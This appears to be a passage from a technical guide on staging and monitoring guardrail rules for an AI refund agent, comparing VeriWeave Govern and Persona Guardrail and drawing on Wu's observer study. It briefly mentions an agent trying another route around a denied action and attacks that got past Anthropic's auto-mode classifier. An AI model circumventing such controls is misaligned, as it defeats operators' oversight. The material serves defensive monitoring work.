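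The study has two weaknesses. In the abstract, Wu claims to have fixed the rules for analysing the enforcing period before it began, but they date from 31 July, five days after enforcement started. By then an audit had already examined the first day's output. Wu also both built and judged the observer, using Anthropic's Claude to help with the code and the paper. Wu discloses this and published the data and protocol, so others can check the counts.

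### Testing the switch

Wu recorded ten faults in the observer itself, two of which would have made promotion meaningless. Wu checked the mode setting before using it and found that the program that launched the observer never loaded the file containing it. Changing the setting to "on" would have had no effect, and shadow mode had seemed to work only because it was the default.

Enforcing mode then had no effect for a day. The software added any verdicts to the list of problems only after building the prompt that produced the quality score. They therefore couldn't change the score, although according to the report they did. An audit of the code found the fault. The results alone wouldn't have revealed it, because there were no verdicts.

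The shop can look for the same faults in R2 with a few planted calls on dummy orders:

| Test | Expected result | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong card, in shadow mode | The log records a flip and the refund runs | The rule or the log is disconnected |
| The same refund, after promotion | The agent gets a denial and the payment provider gets no request | The rule isn't enforced |
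| Refund to the right card, after promotion | The refund runs | The rule blocks too much |
| Refund to the wrong card with R2 switched off, in a sandbox | The refund runs | Another check was doing the blocking |

The sandbox test follows Wu's practice of disabling each pattern in turn and confirming that the failure it guards against then gets through. Wu adopted this practice after finding that 67 checks had been running empty commands for months.

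The planted call has to take the same route as a real one, starting from the agent's application. Wu describes an alert that searched a log for text the monitored program had never written. Its test passed anyway because the test supplied the text itself. The shop should also label its planted calls and leave them out of its statistics. Wu's automated tests added false failures to the observer's production history about three times a day for roughly two months.

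A settings page may show the saved mode instead of the one in force. The PayPal gateway described by Sasidharan and colleagues shows the saved and enforced versions of the policies separately, so an administrator can see when a change has taken effect.

### VeriWeave Govern and Persona Guardrail

VeriWeave Govern checks proposed tool calls against fixed rules and returns "allow", "review" or "deny". The Persona Guardrail software uses a model to check customers' messages and the agent's replies, but not the tool calls in between. Both are rolled out in stages.

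| | VeriWeave Govern | Persona Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Before live traffic | Compare old and new verdicts on saved cases | Meet preset thresholds on three test sets, then pass human review |
| Without enforcement | Log actions, then compute verdicts and study mismatches with existing practice | Compare the new policy's verdicts with the active policy's |
| Limited enforcement | Enforce clear allow and deny rules, and send unclear actions to review | Enforce the new policy for part of the traffic |
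| Full enforcement | Expand once the operator understands changed verdicts, review load and incidents | Make the policy active |
| Published results from live use | None | Two error rates |

VeriWeave's plan suits a company with a new agent and many untested rules, because it begins with the actions the company understands best. However, it has no numerical criteria for moving from one stage to the next. Persona Guardrail has thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed, though the paper doesn't disclose them. Its test sets contain clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. Related conversations and variants of one attack stay in the same set, so the examples used to improve a policy can't reappear in the sets used to approve it.

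Persona Guardrail also treats a disagreement between the new and active policies as a reason to investigate, because either policy could be wrong. It measures errors by having a stronger model label real messages without access to the guardrail's verdict. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report testing VeriWeave only on artificial cases. On 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, it allowed nothing that two human annotators would have stopped, but it sent 30 actions to review that both would have allowed. They report a false-review rate of 20%, which is 30 out of all 150 cases. But the annotators would have allowed only 80 of those cases, so VeriWeave held up 37.5% of the legitimate actions. At that rate, reviewers in a real company would probably get far too many requests.

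*Persona Guardrail* reports that, in live use, fewer than 1% of legitimate messages are blocked and fewer than 2% of bad ones get through. This is better evidence than VeriWeave's, but the paper doesn't give sample sizes for these rates or say how many policies failed at each stage. If the false-block rate were just under 1% per check, up to 18% of conversations with ten customer messages and ten replies (20 checks) could be interrupted. Neither paper shows that its stages prevented harm that an immediate launch would have caused.

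### Limited enforcement

Limited enforcement shows how the agent and customers respond to real denials, which shadow mode can't. The shop could enforce R2 for a random 10% of customers and count how many legitimate refunds still reach customers, how many customers complain, and how often the agent tries another way to complete a denied action.

Trying a rule on a small group of customers takes a long time if the rule has few flips. At 400 refunds a day, 10% of customers account for about 40, and R2 denies 1.5% of those. The shop would see roughly eight denials in two weeks, compared with 42 if it enforced R2 for half of its customers. A small group limits the damage from a faulty rule, but the shop learns little from so few denials. Enforcing R2 for everyone while staff are available to correct mistakes may be more useful.

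Operators can also choose groups that differ in how much control they need. PayPal's gateway runs pilots for named groups over fixed dates, and each pilot can be off, in shadow mode or enforced. Anthropic first offered auto mode to Team customers as a research preview, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It later made the mode the default on most subscription plans but kept it optional for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. People who volunteer for a preview may tolerate more false denials than those who get the feature by default, so their reactions may not be typical.

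The rule should stay the same as it moves from shadow mode to enforcement. Persona Guardrail uses one fixed copy of a policy throughout, but in AWS's example a single command lowers a judge's threshold from 0.7 to 0.65 and promotes the rule, so the version that goes live has never run in shadow mode. The shop should change the threshold first, confirm the effect in the log and then promote the rule without changing it again.

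### Monitoring and demotion

After promotion, the shop can expect about six R2 denials a day. If denials are independent, 13 or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 110, so 13 is a reasonable alarm threshold. A day with none would occur by chance about once in 400 days, so that should trigger an alarm too. Customers may have stopped trying or found a way around the rule, or the rule may be disconnected. The daily planted violation shows whether the rule still works.

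To measure errors, staff need to label a sample of the denials, not just count them, and review some of the refunds that R2 allowed. Complaints help find false denials, but some customers will give up without complaining.

The shop should decide in advance when to demote R2, as it did for promotion. For example, it could demote the rule when staff confirm five false denials in a day, more than three times the expected number. Someone on duty should be able to demote the rule without a meeting, but restoring enforcement should require meeting all the criteria again. In AgentCore, demotion changes the same setting as promotion, and the rule still logs its verdicts, so the shop can see which violations are getting through.

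Sometimes another response is better than demoting a rule to shadow mode. If an edit caused the problem, the shop can restore the previous version, as Persona Guardrail does. If the rule is at fault, the shop can send R2's flips to staff for approval while the developers fix it, so the money stays protected.

Some changes mean that the shop has to repeat part of the test:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
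|---|---|---|
| Model or system prompt | The agent proposes different calls | The sandbox tasks, followed by a close watch on denials |
| New tool | R2 doesn't cover a new `issue_store_credit` tool | A planted violation through every tool that moves money |
| Rule or threshold | The new version allows or denies different calls | A shadow run of the new version while the old one stays enforced |
| Data source | A field changes its name or meaning | Planted calls and the count of incomplete evaluations |

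A new tool is especially easy to overlook, because R2's statistics stay normal while refunds go out through the new tool. A changed data source can be just as easy to overlook. Wu's observer recognised only three job-failure statuses, but the jobs also recorded others, so it could have logged a day when every job failed as a day with no failures.

Editing a rule can improve it in one respect and make it worse in another. *Persona Guardrail* tested successive versions of its policies and reports that accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.7%, while the share of good messages blocked rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Each version was tested on a different set of messages, so the increase in blocked good messages could be due to chance, but anyone checking only accuracy would have missed it.

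Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected legitimate actions, which the shop would need to know before promoting a stricter rule.

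### Too early or too late

Enforcing a rule too early can harm many legitimate users at once. In the airline experiment, 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were wrong, and a short shadow run would have revealed the problem. Staff may also stop trusting the system after such mistakes and work around it. A calculation based on $40 per false denial doesn't include these effects on staff.

The cost of leaving a useful rule in shadow mode is easier to ignore, because nobody complains about a block that didn't happen. During R2's eight-day run, 34 refunds of $200 each went to the wrong cards, and the shop lost $6,800. Enforcing the rule from the start would have wrongly denied 11 refunds, costing $440. Enforcement would have been cheaper even with 90 false denials, or 3% of the refunds. Wu reports that useful defences in the same system had earlier stayed in shadow mode indefinitely because people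 were too cautious.

For R2, asking for approval would have been a better test than silent logging. The 45 flips would have meant about six approval requests a day. If the staff had reviewed as well as the people who saw the best approval card in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, they would have stopped about 26 of the 34 violations. Their decisions would also have labeled most of the flips for the shop, though someone would still have needed to check a sample. Some honest customers would have waited for an answer, but few would have lost a refund.

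R5 should skip the shadow period because the support agent never has a legitimate reason to delete an account, and a single violation in shadow mode could destroy one. The shop can enforce R5 immediately and test it with a planted call on a dummy account. R3 can also start early if the software has already recorded the lookups in open conversations, because a false denial usually adds only one lookup.

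Silent shadow mode best suits the judge that looks for promises of compensation, because its error rate is unknown, it could block many harmless emails, and the shop can usually correct an improper promise afterwards. The test still needs an end date, when the shop must promote, revise or delete the rule.
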